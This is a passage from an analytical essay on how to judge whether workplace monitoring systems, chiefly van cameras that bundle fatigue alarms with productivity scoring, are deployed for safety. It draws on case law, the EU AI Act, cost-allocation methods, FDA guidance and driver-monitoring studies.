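Most deployers have several reasons, and there may be no clear answer to which was primary. Courts in employment disputes have a more precise method. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), an Ohio school board declined to renew the contract of teacher Fred Doyle. Its stated reasons included his call to a radio station about a staff dress code, which was protected speech, and his obscene gestures at students, which were not.

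The Supreme Court set out a two-stage test. The employee must first show that protected conduct was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The employer can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without that factor. The Court did not want a teacher to be better off for having made a controversial phone call than if he had kept quiet.

For a bundle, the same counterfactual reasoning means asking whether the company would have deployed the system without the safety function, and whether it would have deployed the safety function on its own.

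| Would it deploy without the safety function? | Would it deploy the safety function alone? | What the decision depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The other functions |
| No | Yes | The safety function |
| Yes | Yes | Neither in particular, since each was enough |
| No | No | Both together |

In the first row, harm prevention did not drive the decision, and a company that says it did is offering a pretext. The alarm may still save lives, and the revenue defence may still apply. In the second row, the company describes its motives accurately, but the pace scores still need their own justification because they were included without being needed. In the third row, it would be a mistake to insist on one main purpose, because a company that would have paid for either function alone has two sufficient reasons. Wanting to save fuel does not make its concern about crashes less genuine.

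The last row is easy to misread. Suppose the drivers' union would block any camera without an alarm, and the managers would never buy an alarm alone. The managers would not deploy the camera without the safety function, but only because the union would stop them. A "no" to the first question is therefore evidence of concern for safety only when the evaluator knows the reason for it.

Nobody can observe what a company would have done for safety alone, but real events sometimes come close to testing it. If a works council at one depot forbids individual scores and the company installs the alarm there anyway, that is good evidence that it wants the alarm even without the scores. If a faulty update disables every alarm for two months and nobody at head office notices, the company evidently wants the cameras for something else. Rejected price quotations and earlier drafts of the contract can also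 help. The deployer holds most of this evidence, which is a reason to borrow the burden-shifting rule from *Mt. Healthy* as well. Once an evaluator has shown that another function was a substantial factor, a company that claims it would have acted for safety alone should have to prove it.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

Under European law, the legality of some AI systems depends on their purpose. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except with systems intended for medical or safety reasons. Read literally, this exception depends on what someone intends. The Act elsewhere defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so a vendor has considerable control over what counts as the intended purpose.

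The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) reduce that control by adding conditions that don't depend on anyone's state of mind. They limit "safety" to life and health and forbid any other use of the data. The Commission also expects the employer to limit the system to what is strictly necessary, including how long it runs and whom it covers. The employer's own "needs" do not determine what is necessary. One safeguard the guidelines suggest is a written expert opinion on the specific use, obtained in advance.

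The Commission's examples from call centres show how the same technology can fall on either side of the line:

- An employer may not use voice analysis to track whether its staff are angry.
- It may analyse customers' voices for anger, for example to help staff cope with difficult callers.
- It may analyse staff voices for their personal training, but only if the results don't reach human resources and cannot affect assessment or promotion.

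The software could be identical in all three. What matters is whose emotions it infers and what happens to the result.

Cameras used to detect aggressive behaviour in a football crowd will also capture the faces of security guards, who are at work. The Commission places such systems outside the ban because their primary objective is not to assess employees, but the deployer must try to avoid screening staff and must make sure that any screening doesn't harm them. This approach resembles the primary-purpose test in *Edmond* but adds a duty to control the side effect.

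The exception does not cover general stress monitoring or systems meant to detect burnout or depression at work. This is the most debatable of the Commission's limits, since burnout harms people's health and an employer who spotted it early could reduce someone's workload. But the Act's recitals describe serious doubts about whether such systems work reliably across cultures and individuals, and the Commission notes that continuous monitoring through wearables may increase stress. Employers can still ask staff about their workload or use anonymous surveys. If a reliable burnout detector did appear, though, the Commission's narrow reading would prevent employers from using it to protect their staff.

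The ban also has a gap unrelated to purpose, because it covers only inferences from biometric data. The Commission takes such data to include typing patterns but not the content of written text. Farthing and colleagues describe Teramind, a monitoring program that can alert a supervisor when it assesses an employee's email as angry. On the Commission's reading, an employer could use that feature without a safety reason, although data protection law would still apply.

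The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change this ban. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the wording of Article 5(1)(f) unchanged, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists it among the prohibitions in effect since February 2025. Emotion-inference systems that fall outside the ban count as high-risk. Requirements for them, such as risk management, were due to apply from August 2026, but the amending regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones these to 2 December 2027. Until then, an employer who relies on the safety exception has fewer specific duties under the Act than originally planned. Transparency duties, however, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

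The same regulation treats purpose more carefully in a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A provider breaks the rule if generating such material is the system's intended purpose. Whatever purpose it states, a provider also breaks the rule if the system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not added adequate safeguards. A customer breaks it only by using the system to generate such material.

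The Council of the EU text also defines "safety function", a term used in the Act's rules on safety components, as a function whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. A component whose failure would endanger people or property also counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. Protecting property is enough under this definition, but not under the Commission's reading of the emotion exception. A vendor could therefore correctly call its product a safety component and still have no safety reason for inferring anyone's emotions.

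### What an evaluator can observe

Evaluators can judge a company's purpose for a system from its letters and policies, and from how it configures, pays for and maintains the system. Each of these signs can mislead, and a company that expects an inspection can stage some of them.

Default settings are a reasonable place to start, because many customers never change them. If the van camera arrives with pace scoring switched on, the vendor probably expects buyers to want it, but a deployer who leaves it on may not know the setting exists. A setting that someone had to change is better evidence about the deployer. Microsoft Teams, for example, has opt-in features for usage analytics and location awareness, according to Farthing and colleagues, so an employer that uses them has chosen to turn them on. A vendor can make its defaults look modest by shipping the product with scoring switched off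 and having its installers switch it on. This would show up in figures on how many customers run each function.

Who sees the output also helps show what a system is mainly for. A driver has to hear a fatigue alarm, and a dispatcher may need to know that the driver is too tired to continue, but neither needs a ranking of drivers by stops per hour. Teramind gives supervisors a live view of employees' screens and can alert them when someone visits a job-listing site, which looks like a tool for managing staff. A security team might reply that departing employees sometimes take confidential files. Managers can also have a good safety reason to see individual data, since only they can change a rota that repeatedly leaves the same driver exhausted. Access logs and disciplinary files are better evidence than formal access rules, because a company can restrict access on paper while a safety officer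 emails the scores to everyone.

How long a system keeps data should roughly match its purpose. An alarm needs only a few seconds of video, while defending a driver against a false claim may require keeping footage for months, until the deadline for suing has passed. Three years of idle-time records would be hard to explain by either purpose. But a company may keep data for reasons unrelated to safety or performance. The law may require it, or the company may want to use the data to train AI models, a practice Farthing and colleagues note for monitoring data in general. Short retention periods can also mislead, because a company can delete the video after a day but keep the scores computed from it indefinitely, or delete the records that would have shown the alarm failing.

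Sales material often describes functions that a letter to workers leaves out, but it is weaker evidence of why a particular customer bought the product. A vendor may stress fuel savings because the finance director controls the budget, even if the fleet's safety manager asked for the camera. Vendors can also rewrite their websites once regulators start reading them, just as Indianapolis could have replaced its signs, so older versions of the page are useful, as are tender documents and emails from before anyone objected.

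Staff incentives are harder to disguise, because people act on them. If a depot manager's bonus depends on parcels per hour, the manager has a reason to use the camera for speed, whatever head office wrote to the drivers. A company can add a crash target to the bonus scheme for show and give it a weight of 2%, so an evaluator should ask what the company paid out. Even a sincere target can backfire. A manager who loses money for every reported crash may discourage drivers from reporting small ones, which would make the records look better without any fall in crashes.

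Pricing shows what a customer was willing to pay extra for. If the alarm comes free and the company pays £8 a month per van for the scoring module, it evidently values the scores. The free alarm shows much less, since the vendor may include it because it costs almost nothing to run or because an insurer subsidises it. Vendors can also manipulate the comparison. One that charges £19 for the alarm alone and £20 for the whole bundle will sell very few alarms, and can then report that customers don't want them separately. (What each function costs to build or run is a different measure, with its own difficulties.)

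The best evidence of what a system is mainly for may be what the company cuts first when money is short. If it stops recalibrating the alarms but keeps paying for the weekly scores, it fairly clearly values the scores more, since few companies would sacrifice something they valued just to impress an inspector. But a company that cares about safety might make the same cuts. It may have dropped the alarm because drivers ignored it and spent the savings on shorter shifts, or kept the scores only because the contract had a year left to run. A regulator deciding whether to approve the cameras also has no cuts to examine yet, although it can ask what the company did with its last safety system.

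When these signs conflict, the ones that would have been hard to fake deserve more weight. Agreement among the signs that are easy to fake means less than it seems to, because a single compliance team can write the letter, set the retention period and edit the access policy in one afternoon. Evidence that runs against a company's interest, such as the Indianapolis concession, is stronger. Choices made before the dispute, such as which vans got cameras first, are also stronger evidence.

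## Measuring the safety function apart from the rest

A company can want to prevent crashes and still install a pace score that causes some. To find out how each function affects crashes, an evaluator has to compare vans that have it with vans that don't.

The simplest complete comparison is a *two-by-two design*, which tests the safety function and one other function by comparing four systems: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. Medical researchers test pairs of treatments this way. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to a clot-dissolving drug, aspirin, both or neither, with placebos replacing whatever a patient did not get. Comparing the groups can show what each drug does alone and whether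 it does more or less alongside the other.

### Four versions of the van camera

Suppose the parcel company could observe its fleet under all four conditions. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of dollars a year. "Productivity" covers the idle-time reports and pace scores.

| | Neither | Safety only | Productivity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benefit | 0 | 900 | −200 | 700 |
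| Commercial gain | 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Harm to workers | 0 | 150 | 400 | 600 |
| Cost | 0 | 250 | 280 | 300 |
| Net value | 0 | 500 | −80 | 600 |

The safety benefit is the value of the crashes the system prevents. Productivity scoring alone has a negative safety benefit because drivers hurry and crash more often. Harm to workers is the stress, lost privacy and unfair discipline they experience, expressed in money. Net value is the safety benefit plus the commercial gain, minus the harm and the cost.

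The bundle is worth 600 more than having no camera, but the alarm alone is worth 500, so productivity scoring adds only 100. That 100 is what remains of an 800 commercial gain after subtracting 200 for lost safety, 450 for extra harm to workers and 50 for extra cost. Without the commercial gain, adding the scores loses 700, so safety cannot justify adding them. A company that compared the bundle only with having no camera would still call it a success.

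This conclusion doesn't depend on the figure assigned to harm to workers, the most disputable row in the table. Even if the scores did drivers no harm, they would still reduce the safety benefit by 200 and cost another 50. The overall gain of 100 does depend on that figure, and would disappear if the extra harm were 550 instead of 450.

The company might still have a good business case for the scores. After costs they bring in 750, enough to pay drivers 450 for the extra harm and leave 300. But 200 of that has to be set against additional crashes, some of which injure people who have no contract with the company. An evaluator could reasonably accept or reject such a deal, but the case for it would rest on productivity rather than safety.

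If the company really could not have afforded the alarm alone, the baseline is no camera after all, and commercial gain counts as a way to pay for the bundle. Once that gain has covered the bundle's cost of 300, the safety benefit of 700 narrowly outweighs the harm of 600, so the bundle passes. The alarm alone would have offered a safety benefit of 900 against harm of 150, so it matters a good deal whether the company could have afforded it.

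### Main effects and interactions

A function's *main effect* is the average of its effects with and without the other function. Productivity scoring changes net value by −80 without the alarm and by 100 with it, so its main effect is 10. The alarm adds 500 without scoring and 680 with it, so its main effect is 590.

A company that already has the alarm should use the increment of 100 rather than the main effect of 10. Half the weight in the main effect comes from vans with scores and no alarm, which the company doesn't plan to run. Main effects are more useful to a regulator writing one rule for many fleets, if the mix of systems in the study resembles the mix on the road.

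Two functions *interact* when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. The interaction is the value of both together, minus the value of each alone, plus the value of neither. For net value this is 600 − 500 − (−80) + 0, or 180. Walwyn and colleagues explain that the statistician Frank Yates halved this difference so that main effects and interactions would have equal precision. His convention would give an interaction of 90, but the figures here are not halved.

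The 180 is the 230 saved by using one camera for both functions instead of two separate systems, minus the 50 in additional harm that drivers suffer when the functions are combined. The safety row adds nothing, because the alarm prevents 900 worth of crashes whether or not the scores are running. Sharing a lens and a processor makes the system cheaper but no safer. A vendor who says that the functions "work better together" may be describing only the lower cost.

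Real crash figures would be much less certain than these, because crashes are rare and interactions are particularly hard to detect. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why interactions are hard to detect in a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). With equal groups, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of the estimate of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the study needs 16 times as many vans to detect the interaction as to detect the main effect. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, note that many medical trials intended to detect interactions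 are not designed with enough statistical power to do so. A vendor's finding of "no significant interaction" in a small fleet is therefore weak evidence that the scores do not reduce the alarm's benefit.

Researchers can avoid the problem by assuming that no interaction exists. They can then use data from every van to estimate both the effect of the alarm and the effect of the scores. Richard Peto, who promoted such trials in medicine in 1978, described them as giving "two independent answers for the price of one". When the assumption holds, the study does need fewer vans. But a company and its critics often disagree about whether the safety function depends on the others, and a study that assumes no interaction can't settle that disagreement.

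An evaluator who needs only the increment can compare vans that have the alarm alone with vans that have both functions, so no one has to drive with pace scores and no alarm. If the company divides all its test vans between these two groups, it should be able to estimate the increment about as precisely as a four-group trial of the same size would estimate a main effect. Field trials of driver monitoring can use this design whenever the vendor lets evaluators switch off the scores.

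### When the alarm needs the productivity data

The example so far assumes that the alarm works equally well with or without the scores. Suppose instead that it relies on the log of stops to tell how long a driver has gone without a break. Without the log, it sounds too often and drivers learn to ignore it. The safety benefit is now 300 for the alarm alone, −200 for productivity scoring alone, and 700 for both.

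The interaction is 700 − 300 − (−200), or 600. Adding productivity scoring to the alarm now raises the safety benefit by 400 instead of lowering it by 200, so the company has a serious answer to the charge that it added the scores for no safety reason.

It may also want to say how much of the 700 each function contributed. A common way to divide such a joint result is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, explain it as a matter of signing up in order. Each participant receives credit for the change it makes when it joins, and the Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. Two functions can join in only two orders:

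| Order | Credit to the alarm | Credit to productivity scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm first | 300 | 400 |
| Productivity scoring first | 900 | −200 |
| Average | 600 | 100 |

The alarm therefore gets 600 of the safety benefit and productivity scoring gets 100. With two functions, these shares equal the main effects.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing a total that meets all the conditions, or axioms, listed in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry. The shares must add up to the total, a participant who never changes the result must get nothing, and interchangeable participants must get equal shares. If two results are added together, the shares must be too. None of these conditions concerns whether the company should have included a function in the first place.

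A positive share of 100 doesn't show, for example, that the scores are worth their harm, because the Shapley value for safety doesn't include harm to drivers or the company's costs and commercial gain. If the other rows of the table stay the same, adding the scores increases safety by 400, but it also increases harm to drivers by 450 and costs the company 50. Leaving out the commercial gain, that is a net loss of 100.

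It also doesn't show that the alarm needs the scores. The alarm needs the log of stops, and the company may have treated the log and the weekly score as one function only because the vendor sells them together. Suppose that the alarm and the log without the score would prevent 900 worth of crashes, that the log does nothing by itself, and that the score can't run without the log. Dividing the same 700 among three functions gives 600 to the alarm, 200 to the log and −100 to the score. The earlier credit of 100 combined a useful function with a harmful one. The safest choice for the company would be to feed the log to the alarm and drop the score.

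The result also depends on how the company obtained its figures. Shapley values are widely used to explain the predictions of AI models, but researchers disagree about what to compare. One approach estimates what would happen if someone changed a factor while leaving the others alone, and another estimates what the factor's observed value predicts. The two agree only when the factors are independent of each other, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which advises anyone who reports Shapley values to state which kind they are. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) shows that the second approach can credit a factor that has no effect when changed.

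The same thing could happen with vans. If the depots that use pace scores also have the newest vans, they may have fewer crashes because those vans have better brakes. A Shapley value calculated from their records would then count the effect of the brakes as part of the scores' contribution. To avoid this, the company needs figures from vans where it deliberately switched the scores on or off, ideally at random.

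### Sharing the cost: a method from dam building

American engineers faced a similar problem with dams that control floods and generate electricity for sale. *Tennessee Valley Authority Program* describes a 1933 law that required the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, to divide the cost of its Muscle Shoals project and Norris Dam among flood control, navigation, power and other purposes. Charging more to flood control would make the electricity look cheaper. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many American dams, later made it policy that no purpose should subsidise another so that the subsidised purpose's services can sell at lower rates (*EP 1165-2-1*, 1999).

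A company is similarly tempted to put the full cost of its van cameras in its safety budget. It can then announce that it spends $300,000 a year on preventing crashes, while the productivity reports its managers get from the cameras appear to be free.

In 1950 a committee of federal agencies recommended the *separable costs-remaining benefits* method. The Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950) sets it out in steps:

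1. Find each purpose's *separable cost*, which is how much cheaper the project would be without it.
2. Take the purpose's benefit or the cost of providing it by the cheapest alternative, whichever is lower. Nobody should pay more than this for a share in the project.
3. Subtract the separable cost from that figure to get the *remaining benefit*.
4. Add up the separable costs and subtract them from the project's total cost. Divide what is left, the *joint cost*, in proportion to the remaining benefits.

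Applied to the original van camera, whose alarm works without the productivity data, the method gives these figures:

| | Safety | Productivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 900 | 800 | |
| Cost of providing it alone | 250 | 280 | |
| Lower of the two | 250 | 280 | 530 |
| Separable cost | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Remaining benefit | 230 | 230 | 460 |
| Share of joint cost | 115 | 115 | 230 |
| Total share of cost | 135 | 165 | 300 |

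Safety's separable cost is $20,000 because productivity scoring alone would cost $280,000. By this method, the company can fairly attribute $135,000 of its annual spending to safety and $165,000 to productivity. The two functions bear equal shares of the joint cost because each is worth more than it would cost alone, so the remaining benefit of each is the $230,000 saved by sharing the equipment. Applying the Shapley value to the costs would give the same split.

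The costs of larger projects don't divide so evenly. The committee's example is a dam costing $1,765,000. Flood control has a separable cost of $380,000 and an upper limit of $400,000, and its share is $398,000. Power's limits are much further apart, at $600,000 and $1,000,000, and its share is $960,000.

The separable costs-remaining benefits method has faults once a project has more than two participants. Young and colleagues tested it on the water supply of 18 Swedish municipalities, which they combined into six groups. When they raised the total cost from 83.82 million to 87.82 million kronor, one group's bill fell by 160,000 kronor. The method can also charge participants more than they would pay without the others. Three neighbouring groups that could have supplied themselves for 27.26 million kronor would have paid 29.80 million. The Shapley value also overcharged these groups, but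 only by 430,000 kronor. Young and colleagues concluded that no method is best, and that separable costs-remaining benefits may be one of the least fair. A company should worry about these faults if its camera has ten functions rather than two.

No method of allocating costs shows whether a function is worth including. The Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee used cost allocation for purposes such as setting charges. To decide what to build, it required each separable part of a project to bring benefits at least equal to its own cost. A separable part was the smallest one that planners had a practical choice about including. The committee also counted harmful side effects as costs, whether or not anyone compensated the victims. Under this rule, the pace score and the log of stops would each need benefits at least equal to their own costs, and the score's costs would include the stress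 it causes.

The same method does not suit the harm to workers, because it works only when combining purposes produces a saving to share. The two separate systems cause 550 of harm in total and the bundle causes 600, so there is no saving to divide. The useful figure is again the increment, the 450 of harm that productivity scoring adds to the alarm.

### How the FDA reviews one function among several

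Some regulators have to approve a safety function without authority over everything attached to it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but since 2016 federal law has excluded certain software functions from its control. The same law lets the agency consider how those functions affect the ones it does regulate. The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), a nonbinding guidance document, extends this approach to hardware and to other functions that don't need advance review.

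The FDA defines a function as "a distinct purpose of the product", so software that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions. The agency uses "other function" for any function it is not reviewing, so the term depends on the scope of the review and not on whether the function prevents harm.

The assessment has two steps. The manufacturer asks whether an other function affects the safety or effectiveness of the function under review. If so, it asks whether the effect could be harmful. What happens next depends on the answers:

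- If there is no effect, the manufacturer keeps a record of its reasoning for inspectors but doesn't have to send the FDA documents about the other function.
- If the effect could be harmful, the manufacturer has to analyse the risk, reduce it where necessary, and submit the evidence.
- If the effect is helpful, the FDA considers it only when the manufacturer wants credit for it and states the benefit in the product's labelling. The manufacturer must also confirm that a failure of the other function would not harm the one under review.

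In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a device diagnoses brain injuries from electrical signals in the brain and a questionnaire. The FDA would not evaluate the questionnaire itself, but because the diagnosis depends on the answers, the manufacturer would have to show how the device handles inaccurate ones. In another example, an app stores treatment records for a cosmetic device that delivers energy to the body. The app can't transmit anything while the device is delivering energy, so it doesn't affect the treatment and the FDA needs no documents about it.

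FDA approval covers only the function that the agency reviewed. The product may contain others that the agency never assessed, and the FDA intends its public summaries to make this clear. A similar statement about the van camera would prevent the company from presenting approval of the alarm as approval of the pace scores.

The FDA also asks manufacturers to separate the reviewed function from the rest as far as possible. *Separation in design* means keeping their code, data and computing resources apart so that a fault or cyberattack in one is less likely to affect the other. For example, the van camera's alarm might have its own processor and memory, so that it would still sound if the scoring program froze. Separability is slightly different, because it concerns whether the alarm would still work if the company removed the scores. Greater separation makes the alarm less likely to depend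 on the scores and easier to test independently.

Where the functions cannot be separated, the manufacturer should explain how they depend on each other, include that dependence in its hazard analysis, and add controls. It should also reassess the reviewed function whenever it changes another one. Reassessment matters for any product that receives software updates, because a vendor could otherwise get approval for a simple system and add a pace score the following month.

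The FDA's approach would work well for the alarm that relies on the log of stops. The company would have to state that the log improves the alarm, show by how much, and test what happens when the log fails. The approach might work less well for the original camera. Its alarm performs equally well with or without the scores, so a reviewer looking for effects on the alarm could find none, even though the scores cause 200 worth of crashes by making drivers hurry. The guidance includes a question about new causes of hazardous situations, and a careful reviewer could count hurried driving as one. But most of its suggested questions concern shared data, code, memory and screens, and a driver's stress would fall outside the assessment unless it affected the alarm.

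### One model with shared weights

Separating the safety function by design is much harder when the system is a single general AI model. The model's behaviour comes from its *weights*, the numbers set during training, and it uses the same weights to help a defender find a security hole, a student write an essay or a business build a sales website. It has no separate security module for a company to move to its own processor, or sales module to remove.

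The FDA's list of warning signs includes shared code that the reviewed function needs to run. In a general model, nearly everything is shared this way. The agency's advice for functions that can't be separated still applies, but the evaluator ends up with a description of the dependence and a set of controls instead of a safety function that can be tested by itself.

A company could train a smaller model only for security work, but it would be a different product and probably a weaker one, because finding a flaw in a program takes general skill at reading code and reasoning about it. Comparing the two models would therefore mix the effect of removing other functions with the effect of reduced ability. Researchers can also test statistically whether a measure of safety tracks anything beyond general capability, but they can't tell from the result what would happen if a company released the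 model.

It is more practical to separate what people may do with the model. An evaluator can then describe four policies that correspond to the four versions of the van camera:

- Neither: the company does not release the model.
- Safety only: vetted defenders can use it for security work.
- Other only: anyone can use it, but the company blocks security work.
- Both: anyone can use it for anything, including security work.

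Comparing the second and fourth policies isolates the effect of general release on defence. That effect could be positive, because a vetted list will miss some small firms and volunteers who maintain important software, or negative, if attackers gain more than those defenders do. Either way, revenue from selling essay-writing and website-building belongs in the commercial row. A company that needs this revenue to fund the model can make the same argument as the fleet owner who could not afford the alarm alone, and it should offer the same kinds of evidence.

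Access rules don't cleanly separate a model's safety function from its other uses. A vetted defender may use the model for ordinary programming, and a member of the public may disguise a request for an attack as a harmless exercise. Training a model to refuse such requests discourages this misuse but doesn't necessarily remove the model's ability to help with an attack. An evaluator therefore has to test how the policies work in practice, including how often the blocks fail.

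Dividing the cost is even harder. Suppose dropping the security work would save 1% of a model's cost, and a security-only model of equal ability would cost 95% as much as the general one. The company could then attribute anywhere from 1% to 95% of its spending to safety and stay within the dam builders' limits. The method would produce a single figure in that range, but the figure would depend on the estimated cost of a security-only model that nobody has built.

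Choosing between policies also requires the company to keep control of the model. If it publishes the weights, it can no longer limit use to security work, because anyone can download the model and use it for something else.

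## Workplace monitoring: what the safety evidence supports

Researchers have tested vehicle monitors on working drivers, but most of the studies lacked at least one of the four groups needed for a complete comparison. The results suggest that monitoring can improve how people drive when supervisors review the footage with them. There is much less evidence that it prevents crashes, and a study of a US rule for truckers suggests that time pressure can cancel the gain.

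### Warning lights and coaching

Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, put monitors in 315 vehicles at two companies, in local trucking and oil and gas support. Over about two years, they compared a control group with drivers who received feedback. In one period, a light in the cab came on when these drivers made a harsh manoeuvre. In another, they also watched videos of their own risky driving with a supervisor, who coached them.

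When drivers had both lights and coaching, risky driving fell much further than in the control group, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.52 (1 would mean no difference). Adding coaching also reduced risky driving compared with the lights-only period, with a ratio of 0.61. Lights alone gave a ratio of 0.86 against the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 1.43. They might therefore have roughly halved the odds of risky driving or raised them by 43%, so the study did not establish whether lights alone work.

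Bell and colleagues worked with the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). The improvement lasted through about three months of follow-up after the feedback stopped, according to NIOSH's guide for employers, *In-vehicle Monitoring Systems*. The study had no group that received coaching without lights, so it can't show whether the lights added anything to the coaching.

This result doesn't transfer directly to the van camera's alarm, because a harsh-braking light comes on after the event, while a drowsiness alarm may wake a driver before a crash. But it gives employers a good answer to critics who want footage never to leave the cab, because the part that worked required supervisors to watch videos of individual drivers. It supports sharing clips of risky driving, but not tracking stops per hour. NIOSH notes that companies also use these monitors to manage trips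 and save fuel, but Bell and colleagues did not test whether those uses improve safety.

They also measured risky behaviour rather than crashes. NIOSH acknowledges that there is little scientific evidence on which parts of these systems reduce crashes, and it has planned research into which recorded measures predict them. One hard stop, for example, may have been the driver's safest choice, while repeated hard stops may be a sign of fatigue or distraction. A company that pays a bonus for fewer hard stops could discourage some drivers from braking when they should.

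### Improvements without a control group

In 2011, Hickman and Hanowski of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute reported on a video system used at two US trucking companies. The system recorded drivers for four weeks without giving them feedback, and then supervisors used the clips to coach them for 13 weeks. The rate of recorded safety events fell by 38.1% at one company and 52.2% at the other.

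Neither company had a control group. In the study by Bell and colleagues, risky driving declined even among control drivers, so some of the fall that Hickman and Hanowski recorded might have happened anyway. The baseline lasted only four weeks, so an unusually bad month would make the next three look like an improvement. Drivers could also have learned which movements trigger a recording and avoided those without becoming much safer. However, the cameras were already in the cabs during the baseline, so drivers may have been more careful than usual from the start, which would hide part of the benefit.

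Amazon says collisions have fallen 35% since it put cameras in its vans. This is also a before-and-after comparison, although it has the advantage of counting actual collisions.

It also matters who counts the events. In *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's Advanced System Testing Utilizing a Data Acquisition* (2016), the Virginia Tech institute evaluated a monitor that used motion sensors and GPS but no video. The device warned drivers about speeding or an unfastened seatbelt and recorded a violation only if they failed to correct it in time. Between the baseline and the first two weeks of feedback, speeding violations per 1,000 miles fell by 37% and seatbelt violations by 56%. But the researchers, using cameras and sensors they had installed themselves, found no drop in the rate of safety-critical events such as crashes, near-crashes and unintended lane departures.

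A trial in one fleet could easily miss a modest reduction in such rare events. Higher seatbelt use also protects drivers in crashes, even if the number of crashes stays the same. But a manager who saw only the device's own counts would have concluded that driving had become much safer, which the independent measure did not support. The monitor also tracked idling and fuel use, and the evidence on its effect on fuel efficiency was inconclusive.

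### The electronic logging mandate

Since 18 December 2017, the United States has required nearly all truck drivers to record their working hours with an electronic logging device, which is harder to falsify than a paper logbook. The rule was meant to enforce the legal limits on driving hours and so reduce crashes caused by fatigue. According to the University of Arkansas, the Department of Transportation forecast in 2015 that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

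In *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2019) examined millions of roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to 1 September 2018. Many large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers compared the change at small carriers with the change at large ones over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of influences shared equally by both groups, such as a harsh winter.

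Compliance clearly improved. Before the mandate, inspectors found intentional violations of the hours rules in 10.6% of their inspections of independent owner-operators. That fell to 6.0% after strict enforcement began in April 2018, as the researchers explain in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*. They also give the changes in average weekly accidents and unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely, between roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018:

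| Carriers | Unsafe-driving violations | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | +43.4% | +11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | +18.6% | Similar rise |
| Large carriers | +6.5% | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

These raw changes could partly reflect growth in the number of small carriers or in the freight they moved. After allowing for both, Scott and colleagues found no evidence that small carriers' accidents had fallen relative to large carriers', and some evidence that they had risen. In the version published in the *Journal of Operations Management*, which used eight large carriers as the control group, single-truck carriers had 43% fewer hours violations and 26% more unsafe-driving violations after the mandate.

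The study doesn't prove that the official forecast was wrong. Thousands of people die in US truck crashes each year, and a reduction of 26 deaths would be hard to detect in less than nine months of data. Differences between small and large carriers could also have affected the results. For example, if police began stopping more speeding drivers on the routes that small carriers use, recorded violations would rise without any change in driving. The researchers encourage others to replicate their findings. Still, if the forecast was right, accidents should have fallen most at the carriers whose compliance improved most, and the data point in the opposite direction.

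### How time pressure cancels a safety gain

The researchers attribute this to how drivers are paid. Most for-hire interstate drivers are paid by output, so a driver who can no longer work illegal extra hours loses income unless they work faster. A driver who used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours, averaging 55 miles an hour, has to average 60 to cover the same distance in 11 hours.

The smaller the share of crashes a device addresses, the less hurrying it takes to cancel the benefit. Suppose fatigue causes 10% of a fleet's crashes and a device prevents 40% of those, cutting total crashes by 4%. If drivers then hurry and the other 90% of crashes become 5% more frequent, that adds 4.5%, and the fleet has slightly more crashes than before. These figures are invented, but they show that a device can do what its makers promise without making the fleet safer. According to the University of Arkansas,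 research has found only a fairly limited link between fatigue and fatal truck accidents, and a much stronger one between unsafe driving and fatal crashes.

In this case, the pressure came from how drivers are paid, not from a score on the device. Removing the pace score from the van camera might therefore achieve little if the parcel company still paid by the parcel. The company could protect the alarm's benefit by also reducing the number of stops on a route. Scott and colleagues similarly suggest that more flexible limits might help truckers at small firms, which lose hours waiting to load and unload.

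Workers also face this choice between speed and safety off the road. In *Artificial intelligence for worker management*, a report for EU-OSHA, Reinhold, Järvis and colleagues (2022) warn that a worker under pressure from an algorithm may remove a machine's safety guard to finish sooner, or take a faster but more dangerous delivery route. The report draws on earlier literature and interviews with experts, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

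### Tests of AI cameras

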